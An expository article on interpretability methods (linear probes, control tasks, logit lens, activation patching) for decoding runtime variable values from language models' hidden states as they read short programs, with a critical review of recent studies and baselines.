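# Reading runtime variable values from the hidden states of language models

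## What does it mean to look for a variable's value inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Much of the text these models learn from is source code. When a program runs, its variables take on values, most of which appear nowhere in the program's text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, try to recover these values from the internal numbers that a model produces while it reads the code. They want to know whether a model that predicts a program's output has worked through the program in some form or reached the answer another way. Most of their evidence comes from short synthetic programs, tested on either small networks trained for a single study or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These results may not carry over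 to the largest commercial models or to real software.

A five-line Python program is enough to show what they look for:

```
a = 3
b = a + 4
for i in range(3):
    b = b + i
print(b)
```

`range(3)` gives 0, 1 and 2, so the loop body runs three times. The variable b takes the values 7, 7, 8 and 10, and the program prints 10. The program's text contains the numbers 3, 4 and 3, but not 7, 8 or 10.

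A runtime value is the value that a variable holds when the program runs, whether or not the code spells it out. The runtime value of a is 3, which anyone can copy from the first line, while b's 7 takes an addition. The program state is the values of all variables at one point in the execution, and the execution trace is the ordered record of the lines executed with the program state after each. For the example the trace runs as follows. (Python also visits the loop header one last time to find that `range(3)` has run out; the table omits that visit.)

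| Step | Line executed | a | b | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a = 3` | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | `b = a + 4` | 3 | 7 | – |
| 3 | `for i in range(3):` | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | `b = b + i` | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | `for i in range(3):` | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | `b = b + i` | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | `for i in range(3):` | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | `b = b + i` | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 9 | `print(b)` | 3 | 10 | 2 |

Published definitions of program state differ in ways that change such a table. *TRACED* (Ding, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) defines the state after a line as the values of all traced variables, but when a line runs several times it keeps only the values from the last run. Under that rule, the loop body has a single state, in which b is 10, and the 8 is not recorded. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a variable's type in the state along with its value. It also separates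 runtime information, which exists only while the program runs, from inputs and outputs. In the example, the 8 is only runtime information, while the 10 is also the output.

In the REval benchmark, a model is given a program and an input and must predict the value and type of a variable after a particular line. Other tasks are to predict whether a line runs, which line comes next and what the program outputs. Across these four tasks, the models of the time averaged 44.4%. These answers are text the model writes, so they don't show how the model got a right answer, or whether the value existed somewhere inside it when the answer was wrong. Looking for the value inside the model means reading the network's intermediate numbers directly.

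### What a transformer stores while it reads code

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are short strings such as `b` or `4`, and turns each into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token position collect information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector already at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is a hidden state.

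In models that generate text, attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. At the `=` in the second line, the model can use `a = 3` and `b`, but not the `a + 4` that follows. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a fixed set of weights, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the next token. A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and produces one next-token prediction. To write a second token, the model appends the first to its input and runs another pass, so a model that writes out its intermediate steps gets a new pass for each token. The number of layers in a single pass is the same whether a program's loop runs three times or three hundred.

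These rules limit where the model could hold b's initial value, 7. It cannot be at the `b` that opens the second line, because the model has not yet processed the sum there. The earliest possible position is the `4` that ends the assignment, and a model that computes values as it reads would hold the 7 there or at the line break after it. The model might instead compute the sum only at a later mention of b, such as the one in `print(b)`, or at the final position, where it has to produce the output. Loops make values harder to locate because the line `b = b + i` appears once in the text but runs three times. No token position belongs to b after the second iteration, so a researcher looking for the 8 has no obvious place to look.

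Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, set out similar alternatives for English text about objects being put into boxes and taken out. A model could track the contents of every box sentence by sentence, or it could wait until the question names a box and then gather only the information about that box. In the second case, it could still apply the changes in order, with early changes in lower layers and late ones in higher layers, or it could combine them all at once.

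Depth matters as well as position. In the earliest layers, the vector for the `4` encodes little beyond the token itself. That vector can encode the 7 only after some layer has brought in the 3 from the first line and the model has combined the two numbers. Researchers therefore test each layer separately to find where a value appears.

### How to build a linear probe

The usual method is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen quantity from hidden states. A researcher generates many programs and runs each under a tracer, a tool that stops after every line and logs the variables. Ding and colleagues traced C programs this way because they needed runtime values as training labels. They turned off compiler optimisations, stepped through each program line by line in the debugger gdb, and printed every variable in scope. After tracing, the researcher feeds the program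 text, without the logged values, to the language model and stores the hidden states at the chosen position in each layer. The trace supplies the label for each stored state. The language model's parameters stay frozen throughout.

For each layer the researcher fits a separate classifier of the form

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix of learned weights with one row for each candidate value, and b is a vector of learned offsets (no relation to the variable b). Each row of W gives its candidate a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b until the true value tends to get the highest probability. If the probe then picks the true value on programs it has never met, the hidden state contains enough information to identify that value by weighted sums alone.

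Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, applied this form to short deterministic Python programs and read the hidden state at the final position of the prompt. They randomised the variable names and executed every program to check its answer. They restricted answers to the digits 0 to 9 so that each answer is a single token, which excludes the example program because it prints 10. They added an eleventh class for states from which no digit is recoverable, since a probe on an early layer would otherwise have to pick a digit at random.

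A probe's accuracy is meaningful only on programs unlike those it was trained on. The collection that Ding and colleagues used holds up to thousands of solutions to the same programming challenge, so a random split would have put near-copies on both sides. They trained on 1,805 challenges and kept 95 others only for testing. Choosing a layer by its test accuracy can also inflate the result, because the best score among dozens of layers is partly luck. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, left out one of their own earlier plots for this reason. They compare their probes with the present-set baseline, 1/K, the accuracy of guessing among the K candidate values that appear in the prompt.

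### Whether the probe did the work

Hidden states in Ding and colleagues' model have 768 numbers, so a probe that reads ten digits from them has 7,680 weights. With that many weights, the probe can learn a lot on its own, and a high score could reflect what the probe learned as much as what the hidden states contain.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They worked with ELMo, a language model that predates the large transformers, and with part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. Nothing about English connects a word to its random tag, so a probe can do well only by recognising the word and memorising the tag. They then defined

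selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The bigger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but far better at memorising, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the nonlinear layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so choosing the layer with the most accurate probe is a questionable way to locate a computation.

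Many studies use a simpler control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the labels at random across the examples, retrained the probe, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Hewitt and Liang's control detects a probe with too much capacity, because words recur between training and test data, and a probe that memorises each word's random tag will do well on the test data. After a full shuffle, memorising the training set doesn't help on new examples, so even a very large probe should score at about chance. If it scores higher, the cause is usually an imbalance in the labels or a leak between the training and test sets. A probe on runtime values could need both checks, with a fixed random digit for each variable name or each literal number in place of Hewitt and Liang's tags.

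A probe could also score well by recognising a hidden state's position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks for this in probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so position alone helps predict success. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-within-position control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A probe could use the same shortcut on programs built from a template, because the third line of every program may tend to hold similar values.

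*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity as a measure. It built a probe out of a prompt, which scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity ranked this probe the worst of those tested, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a probe can do well on a random task only if the probe itself learns the task. Hidden states carry the identity of the word, and when that identity is prominent, any labelling of words is easier to read, even a random one. Hewitt and Liang themselves suggest this as the reason for the gap between ELMo's two layers.

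In arithmetic, the probe may also do the addition itself, and neither control detects this. Suppose the hidden state at the `4` holds a 3 along one direction and a 4 along another, and no 7 anywhere. A linear probe can still answer 7 by giving each candidate s the score s(x + y) − s²/2, where x and y are the two stored numbers. The score is linear in x and y and peaks at s = x + y. With 3 and 4 stored, 7 scores 24.5, while 6 and 8 each score 24. Random labels would not expose this, because the probe adds the numbers without memorising anything. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to show that the representation encodes the property. That goes a little too far, at least for runtime values, because the hidden state may encode only the numbers being added.

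### The logit lens and activation patching

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes the logit lens as applying the model's own unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. If the token `7` gets the top score at the end of the second line, the hidden state already favours 7 as the output. The lens needs no training, so it cannot memorise labels. However, it detects a value only in the form the model uses for output. If a model held 7 along directions that later layers convert into an output token, the lens would miss it. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, which recovers some of these cases but also brings back some of the probe's flexibility.

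Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used both kinds of reading on one model. They trained a three-layer transformer on chains of arithmetic modulo 50. Between question and answer, the model takes six latent steps, in which it passes vectors to itself instead of writing text. For two-step problems, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate value an average probability between 0.359 and 0.709 across the latent steps, while a linear probe on the same steps came close to 1.

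Chen, Guo and colleagues point out that a probe and a lens each use their own readout in place of the computation the model would have done above the layer being read. Either can therefore recover a value that the rest of the network never uses.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state by replacing that state. Suppose a second copy of the example program has `a = 5` as its first line, so it prints 12 instead of 10. An experimenter runs the model on both programs, then reruns it on the second, replacing the hidden state at the `4` that ends `b = a + 4`, at some layer, with the one from the first program. If the output changes from 12 to 10, the replacement state carried something the answer depends on. If the output stays the same, either the state at that position and layer did not matter or later layers got the same information from elsewhere, for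 instance from the 5 in the first line.

A value can be decodable from a hidden state even where the model isn't using it, as Liang and Pan's system shows. They corrupted one input so that the intermediate value came out wrong, then copied hidden states back from a correct run. Copying at the marker that opens the latent steps restored accuracy to 100%. Copying at the first latent step restored it to around 80%, and at the second to around 70% in the earlier layers. Copying at later steps restored nothing. Yet the intermediate value was decodable at all six positions, so someone relying on a probe alone could have wrongly concluded that the model used it at each one.

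A successful patch is also ambiguous, because it moves everything stored in the hidden state. In the example, the vector at the `4` might contain the finished 7, or it might contain the 3 and the instruction to add 4, which a higher layer would then carry out. The output would be 10 either way. Researchers narrow down the possibilities by patching at several layers and combining patches with probes. The most convincing studies use three or four methods on the same positions.

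### From predicted outputs to decoded states

The first neural networks to run programs in this sense were judged only by their output. *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input one step at a time, to read short Python programs character by character and produce what they print. The programs contained arithmetic, assignments, if-statements and unnested loops, much like the example above but with longer numbers. One starts at 8584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567, and prints 25011. The network had about 2.5 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

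Zaremba and Sutskever scored each output digit with the correct earlier digits supplied, and they warned that this makes the network look better than it is. Their samples also show how a network can get part of an answer right without doing the addition. For a program that starts at 1079 and adds 4729 ten times, the correct output is 48369, and the network trained with their best method produced 48009. The last digit can be found without running the loop, because ten times any whole number ends in 0, so the result must end in 9, as 1079 does. They said they did not know how heavily the network relied on memorisation, and they did not try to decode its hidden states.

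Work on decoding states that change began with text about simple worlds. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave BART and T5, two transformers with a separate encoder that reads the input, descriptions of beakers of coloured liquid followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain. A linear probe on T5 recovered the final contents of all the beakers in only 14.3% of cases, and of single beakers in 75.5%. The second figure is only modestly above the 62.7% that comes from assuming that nothing changed and the 64.9% from a probe on an untrained network. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026), Kim and Schuster (2023) later found that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

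The same paper also contained an early experiment similar to activation patching. Li and colleagues took two texts, one that empties the first beaker and one that empties the second, and transplanted the vectors for the second beaker's description from one encoding into the other. After the transplant, 75.4% of the next instructions T5 wrote were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed texts, so the encoding affected what the model wrote. These encoders attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which is why a beaker's final state could be encoded at its first mention, before the text had poured anything. This does not carry over to current code models, whose attention only looks backwards, because the hidden state at the first `b` in a program cannot depend on what a later line does to `b`.

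In 2023, Ding and colleagues further trained UnixCoder, a model trained on code as plain text, on 121,319 execution traces to predict each variable's value and whether its line runs. They sorted values into 30 broad categories, so that 7, 8 and 10 all count as "Positive Regular", the category for integers from 1 to 10,000. On held-out challenges, the new model predicted every variable in a program correctly 49.2% of the time, against 39.3% for UnixCoder after the same fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller for single variables, at 89.2% against 87.8%. The experiment showed that training on traces helps a model estimate execution, but it did not test whether a model trained only on code as text forms runtime values on its own. The categories were also too broad to distinguish small numbers such as 7 and 8.

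Later work on probes, lenses and patches addresses two questions. The first is whether a readout can recover b's value, 7 or 8, from a hidden state at a known position and layer, in programs that were not used to fit the readout. The second is whether the model computed that value. A good probe score cannot settle this, because the number might come straight from the program text or from arithmetic inside the probe, and the model's answer might not depend on it.

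## Is the decoded value computed by the model or copied from the program text?

Suppose a probe correctly reports that `a` holds 3 in the five-line program above. The program's first line contains the 3, and attention can copy it to any later position without doing arithmetic. The probe would score the same whether the model had run the program or only copied the digit. Ravulapalli and Chadha call this problem surface presence, meaning that the value the probe should recover already appears in the prompt. Hewitt and Liang's random labels do not help here, because the probe has memorised nothing and the hidden state does contain a 3.

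A guesser who understands no code can use the same fact by collecting the K different numbers in the text and picking one at random. If the target is among them, the guess is right 1/K of the time, the present-set baseline; otherwise it is always wrong. The table applies this to the five-line program and to three sample programs from Chen and colleagues. Their answers are all single digits, so the guesser considers only one-digit numbers.

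| Program | Value to decode | One-digit numbers in the text | Score of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-line program, value of `a` | 3 | 3, 4 | 1/2 |
| Five-line program, value of `b` after line 2 | 7 | 3, 4 | 0 |
| Function that returns 7 or 3 depending on its input | 7 | 3, 7 | 1/2 |
| Three nested functions applied to 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| Loop that swaps two variables and adds 1, four times | 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 0 |

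The nested functions turn 2 into 3 by arithmetic, and the 3 in the test `if x > 3` matches that result only by coincidence.

In Value Tracking, one of the six task families in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the program passes an input through functions or containers without changing it, so the answer always appears in the text. Probe accuracy at the best layer averaged 94.2% across 16 models on this family, against 63.3% on the Function Call family, where the code also does arithmetic on the value. Average accuracy over the first 15% of the layers was already between 20% and 72%, depending on the model and the task, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. Copied digits could explain part of this early accuracy. Some digits may also have been more common as answers, because the program generators did not force all ten to occur equally often. Copying is probably not the whole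 explanation, since in the Loop family, where the answer need not appear in the text, the probe was first right at about 12% of the model's depth, close to the 10% for Value Tracking. These depths are rough because a lucky early guess also counts as a first success.

### Nearly four times chance, or no better than guessing

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran into this problem with ordinary Python. They took reference solutions to short programming problems from MBPP and HumanEval and traced them with Python's `sys.settrace`, which gives access to a running program's local and global variables (*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, 2026). The probe's target was a variable's final value in the trace, which the four code models they tested predicted correctly 70 to 75% of the time.

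There were ten possible target values, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10. For three of the four models, the probe's accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.37, above the threshold of twice chance (0.20) that the researchers had set in advance.

However, each prompt contained only about three candidate values, so picking at random among the numbers in the prompt would score about 0.31, which exceeds the 0.20 threshold without running any code. Relative to this present-set baseline, instead of 0.10, the same accuracies are 0.9 and 1.2 times the baseline. The 95% confidence interval included the present-set baseline for all four models.

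That baseline is approximate and can be too high or too low. It assumes that the target always appears in the prompt. If the target appeared in only half the programs, random guessing would score about 0.16, and a probe at 0.31 would be well above it. Ravulapalli and Chadha do not report how often the target appears. The baseline also assumes that the guesser picks at random. When code sets a variable once and never changes it, the final value is written right beside the variable's name, and copying it from there will beat 1/K without executing anything. Copying could therefore explain the probe's entire score on these programs, but the figures do not prove that it does.

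Two further checks on the same programs were inconclusive. The probe favoured the executed value over the most recent one, 0.25 against 0.12, so it was not simply picking up the last number in the text. But 0.25 is no better than a random pick among the numbers present. The researchers also fed the decoded value back to the model to see whether this corrected its errors. On a DeepSeek model, the cleanest case, the decoded value did better than a deliberately wrong one, 0.49 against 0.33, but wrong values also repaired errors on every model. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports this kind of check on synthetic prompts, where a wrong value lowered accuracy in all 18 runs. If a wrong value helps, some of the benefit does not come from the value itself, so a repaired answer is weak evidence that the probe found something the model held.

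### Boxes, CRUXEval and tracked variables

In the Boxes task, which Tang and colleagues studied, an English text describes objects being put into boxes and taken out, then ends with a question about one box. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe recovered the initial description with 0.54 to 0.87 accuracy, but the state after the operations with only 0.00 to 0.29. A probe on this task mostly recovers where the text first placed an object, not where the object ended up.

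Tang and colleagues built two safeguards into their own probes on Boxes. Their vocabulary has 100 objects and a box holds at most three, so a probe that always answers "absent" would be right almost every time. For this reason, they also report accuracy on only the objects that the prompt mentions. The second safeguard is a set of mention probes, which predict whether an object occurs anywhere in the text, to see what a hidden state encodes before any tracking. On the mentioned objects, probes for the contents of the queried box reached nearly 0.9 in CodeLlama-13B, where guessing gives about 0.5. This accuracy is for a yes-or-no question about each object, so it is not comparable with the 0.00 to 0.29. The more important limitation for code is that every correct answer in Boxes is a word from the text. The task can show that a model selects the right word among those present, but it never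 requires the model to produce a new value.

CRUXEval comes closer to testing computation because its output-prediction task, CRUXEval-O, requires a model to predict what a short Python function returns for a given input. Ravulapalli and Chadha fixed their criteria in advance, and none of the four models met them. They consider the test underpowered, which seems right, since it left only 7 to 12 wrong answers per model and their plan required 40. With seven wrong answers, one more correct prediction raises a probe's accuracy by 14 percentage points. Their control for copied literals was more informative. At the position where the answer should begin, a probe recovered the function's input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance, but the computed output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance.

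The benchmark itself can supply more errors. When Chen and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a 200-example sample, it answered 50.5% correctly, which leaves about 99 wrong answers. A probe that chooses from a fixed list of single tokens can use only some of these errors, because many of the correct outputs are several tokens long.

The one clearly positive result came from programs in which a model had to follow a variable's value. On six models, and only on trials where the model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the present-set baseline. It also favoured the right value over the most recent one by a factor of 5.5. The recovered value was the model's second-ranked value in apparently 29 to 41% of cases, and the probe did not beat the model's output scores on any of the six models.

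Ravulapalli and Chadha use this experiment as their positive control. They say the target doesn't appear on the surface of the prompt because the task requires following a value through the program, but a task can require that even when the value is in the prompt. For example, in a program that runs `a = 3`, then `b = a`, then `c = b`, finding `c` takes three steps, although the 3 is in the text. Their baseline also suggests that the values are in the prompt, since 1/K is the score for guessing among values that appear there. They don't give the programs or the value of K, so a reader can't tell whether the models had to do arithmetic or only work out which constant a variable currently held.

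Some of the material needed for checking is also missing. Ravulapalli and Chadha say in their appendix that an earlier analysis release is public but does not yet include their revised source package and corrected figures. They have not released the saved hidden states, output scores, trial splits and audit code behind their comparison of decoders (described below), or the saved files behind their counts of error types and steering results. They never committed the code that produced their probe results for the OLMo-2 training checkpoints or the figures for one larger model, gpt-oss-20B. Their statistics on coding agents come from a transcribed internal summary without the underlying records. They do not list the computed-state tests among these gaps, and most headline numbers come from released result files, but they concede that the gaps limit independent reproduction.

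### How the results fit together

The three failures are consistent with the success on tracked variables, because they came from tests that could detect little. On the MBPP and HumanEval solutions, a good probe would have scored about the same as a good guesser. CRUXEval had too few errors to detect anything but a very large effect. Boxes compared an object's first position with its last, and both were in the text. The failures therefore do not show that computed values are missing from the hidden states. The tracked-variable result shows that a probe can find the right value when the model answers wrongly, but it leaves open whether the model computed that value or copied it from the program text.

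The results on tracked variables are in tension with one result in *Legible Failures*. Ravulapalli and colleagues gave models lists of word pairs, such as a noun and the task assigned to it, and tested whether a probe could recover the pair that a question asked about. When a later instruction overwrote a pair, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors fell to near the present-set baseline (0.307 for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model). Accuracy was no better when the prompt stated that the later instruction wins (0.221 with the rule, 0.249 without it). A Python variable that the program reassigns is also an overwritten pair, yet the probe did well there on six models. The models may differ, or Python's familiar syntax may make an overwrite easier to follow than an instruction about word pairs. Neither paper compares the two cases directly.

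### What a sound test needs

The target should not appear in the prompt. Chen and colleagues' generator already discards programs whose result is not a single digit, and it could also discard those whose result occurs in the text. This filter would create a smaller shortcut. If the text contains three different digits, a probe can learn that the answer is one of the other seven, which raises chance accuracy from 0.10 to 0.14. The answers should also vary, because a probe can do well by learning the most common one. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that some targets that did not appear in the prompt had too few distinct outputs, such as empty lists, empty strings and booleans.

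The model must also make enough mistakes. When it answers correctly, it is about to write the value, so a probe near the last layer will find that value there almost regardless of how it arose. Errors are the trials on which the hidden state might contain something that the answer lacks. For n errors and a true probe accuracy p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.19 for 7 errors, 0.14 for 12 and 0.08 for 40. Ravulapalli and colleagues required at least 30 expected errors in a test set of 200 prompts and excluded Qwen2.5-14B, which made about four. On the remaining 14 models, the probe beat the present-set baseline of 0.125 by an average of 0.196.

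A probe that recovers the correct value when the model answers incorrectly still needs to be compared with a decoder trained on the model's output scores. The model calculates those scores from its final hidden state, so they can contain no more information about the answer than that state does, and the top-scoring token usually contains much less. Comparing the probe only with the model's answer therefore doesn't distinguish information that never reached the scores from information that the scores contain but the top-scoring token doesn't.

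Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the right answer is either 0 or 1 and the final hidden state contains it. The model always gives the answer 0 a score of 0. It gives the answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is right and −1 when 1 is right, so it always answers 0. A probe on the hidden state would be correct on every error, but so would a decoder of the scores, because the score for the answer 1 depends on which answer is right. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the knowledge failed to reach the output.

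They then ran the comparison on Pythia-1.4B with word pairs, where all the values are in the prompt. On 193 test prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder of the final hidden state was right 14.0% of the time and a decoder of the output scores 18.1%. The two were indistinguishable on log loss, which also accounts for each decoder's confidence. Each decoder had only 20 training examples per class, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

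Probing experiments need a control for recency. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* that models asked to report a value from a long prompt often picked the wrong candidate because of a bias towards recent ones. A probe may pick up the same bias, and it would then score well on programs whose last assignment often decides the output, even if it were not reading a computed value.

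Ravulapalli and colleagues removed this advantage by keeping the list of eight word pairs and its order fixed and asking about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that responds only to which words are present, or to the last word, gives the same answer all eight times and scores 1/8. Their probes beat that score on 15 of 16 models, by 0.371 on average. In a separate replication with four pairs, on the four models tested with this control, the probe gave the newly requested word 73.3 to 86.6% of the time and the originally requested one only 9.5 to 13.2%. The equivalent control for the five-line program is to change `print(b)` to `print(a)` and check that the decoded value changes from 10 to 3.

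This control shows that a probe's output changes with the question. A probe can also pass it when the model copies every answer from the list, as it does with word pairs, so the control must be combined with targets that don't appear in the prompt.

### Stronger baselines for surface cues

The present-set baseline accounts only for random picking. A stricter method is to train a classifier on the text alone, so that it can use any shortcuts there. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) did this for variable roles, which describe what a variable is for, such as counting steps or keeping the best value found so far. It trained one baseline on fragments of the variable's name and another on fragments of the preceding code. For variables that keep the best value so far, the code baseline reached an average precision of 0.90, against 0.95 for probes on hidden states.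 Guessing would score 0.50, so most of that probe's apparent success was available from the text.

They then edited programs so that a variable lost its role, and tested whether a probe scored the original higher than the edited version. Probes did so in 81 to 88% of pairs and the code baseline in 75%, so the hidden states added some information beyond the baseline. But at their usual cut-off, the probes still assigned the old role to 68 to 71% of the edited variables. Giving a variable a neutral name barely affected the probes. The same text-only baseline would also be useful for runtime values, where it would measure how often a short program's result can be guessed from its numbers and keywords.

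Comparison with a text-only classifier cannot reveal whether a probe does the arithmetic itself, the problem that arose when a hidden state at the `4` held a 3 and a 4 but no 7. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) includes a control for this. It trains a language model from scratch on programs that move a robot. The training text includes each program's initial and final states but omits the robot's position and direction in between. For the baseline, a probe learns to predict the intermediate states that the same programs would produce under different rules, which were not used in the model's training text. If the probe learns these rules as easily as the true ones, it must be executing the programs itself.

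In the five-line program, an altered rule might make `+` mean subtraction, so that `b = a + 4` gives −1 instead of 7. If the hidden state held only the operands 3 and 4, a linear probe could learn −1 as easily as 7, since both are weighted sums of the operands. If the model had already computed 7 and kept no separate copy of the operands, the probe would do much better on 7.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) uses a different test for values that are missing from the prompt. Its model writes a program from examples of inputs and outputs, and the paper trains small probing classifiers to extract the states that the unfinished program would reach on those inputs. The prompt contains the outputs but no intermediate states, so the model could copy a correct program's last state, and only the earlier states test computation.

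Ravulapalli and Chadha cite three studies outside program execution that reported a gap between probe and output on targets a model has to work out. The studies covered counting repeated tokens, errors in arithmetic, and counting objects in images. Ravulapalli and Chadha take these results as a sign that their own failure to find a gap reflects the weakness of their tests. They say a decisive experiment on ordinary Python would need targets absent from the prompt, enough errors, and a calibrated comparison with the output scores. None of their tests on executed code met all three conditions.

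## Does a model keep a table of all variables as it reads?

A Python interpreter keeps a table of variable names and values and updates it after every line. A language model could do something similar with its hidden states, or it could wait until the prompt asks for a value and then search the text for the right assignment. The program below shows the difference. Its last line asks for the value of `z`.

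```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

Under the table hypothesis, the hidden state at the end of each line contains the whole program state. After the third line, a probe could read `b = 8`, `k = 3` and `q = 8` from that one vector. Under the look-up hypothesis, the model does not work out the value of `q` until it reaches the last line, where it traces `z` to `q`, `q` to `b` and `b` to 8.

The model could also do something in between by working out each line's value as it reads the line and storing it at that line's own position. For example, it would store `q`'s value, 8, at the `b` that ends `q = b`. This distributed table would contain all the values before the query, but no single vector would hold them all.

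The work needed to answer the query depends on its referential depth, which is the number of assignments to follow from the queried variable to a constant. Each assignment is one hop, and `z` has a depth of 3.

### Following one chain through the layers

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on programs of this kind. Each 17-line program has 16 assignments and a query. Variables are lowercase letters, and each assignment sets one to a digit or to the value of an earlier variable. The queried variable has a referential depth of 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal numbers of programs at each depth. The other assignments form distractor chains, which are either unconnected to the queried variable's chain or branch off from it. Wu and colleagues made the generator favour long distractor chains because, in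 early versions, models could find the answer by looking for the longest chain.

The transformer has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters and was trained only on these programs. It answered over 99.9% of the test programs correctly.

The model learned this in three phases. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned to answer with the digit on the first line or, in some cases, the second. Long chains tend to start near the top of a program, so this shortcut is right surprisingly often. Between steps 34,000 and 105,400, accuracy rose to over 99% at every depth. Training runs from six random starting points went through the same phases.

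The fully trained model still uses the shortcut when the answer is on the first line and the chain has two or more hops. In these cases, the earliest layers move the digit directly to the end of the prompt without following the chain, and accuracy drops sharply if the program has fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. For answers on later lines, the model uses a more general method, which Wu and colleagues traced with activation patching.

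They changed the digit at the start of the chain, copied hidden states from the altered run into the original one, and checked which of these changed the output to the new digit. They also patched attention heads one at a time. A layer's attention is made up of heads, each of which can copy different information between positions. Head 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6.

One of their worked examples contains the chain from `z` to `q` to `b` to 8, and the table shows how the 8 moves along it. The heads were identified from averages over many programs, and they match the hops only approximately.

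| Position | How the 8 gets there | Main heads |
|---|---|---|
| `8` in `b = 8` | The program text contains it | – |
| `b` in `q = b` | Copied from the line that sets `b`, around layers 6 and 7 | 6.5, and less strongly 7.7 |
| `q` in `z = q` | Copied from the line that sets `q`, around layers 7 and 8 | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| `z` in `#z:` | Copied from the line that sets `z`, by about layer 10 | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
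| `:` in `#z:` | Copied from the queried variable, in the last layers | 11.2, 11.3, 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in more than one hop, which suggests that the model stores values in a similar form at different positions.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs for the answer. I don't think that follows for the lines before the query. Attention in this model only looks backwards, so the hidden state at the `b` in `q = b` is the same whether the program later queries `z` or `k`. If the 8 is already at that position, the model put it there before it read the query. At most it could guess which variable would be queried, because the generator favors long chains when it picks one. The patching results therefore fit a distributed table better than a search that starts at the query, and only the final step from the query to the line that set `z` is a look-up.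 However, the averaged results cover only positions on the queried chain, so the claim that distractor lines also hold their values rests on this argument, not on a measurement.

Another experiment supports the idea that each line stores its own entry. Wu and colleagues trained two sparse linear classifiers on the hidden states at the last token before each line break, one for the digit and one for the name of the variable on the left. The classifiers gave 10 directions in the hidden state for digits and 26 for names. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08%. Each line's last position therefore holds a value together with its variable's name, which the model needs to look up the value when the name appears again.

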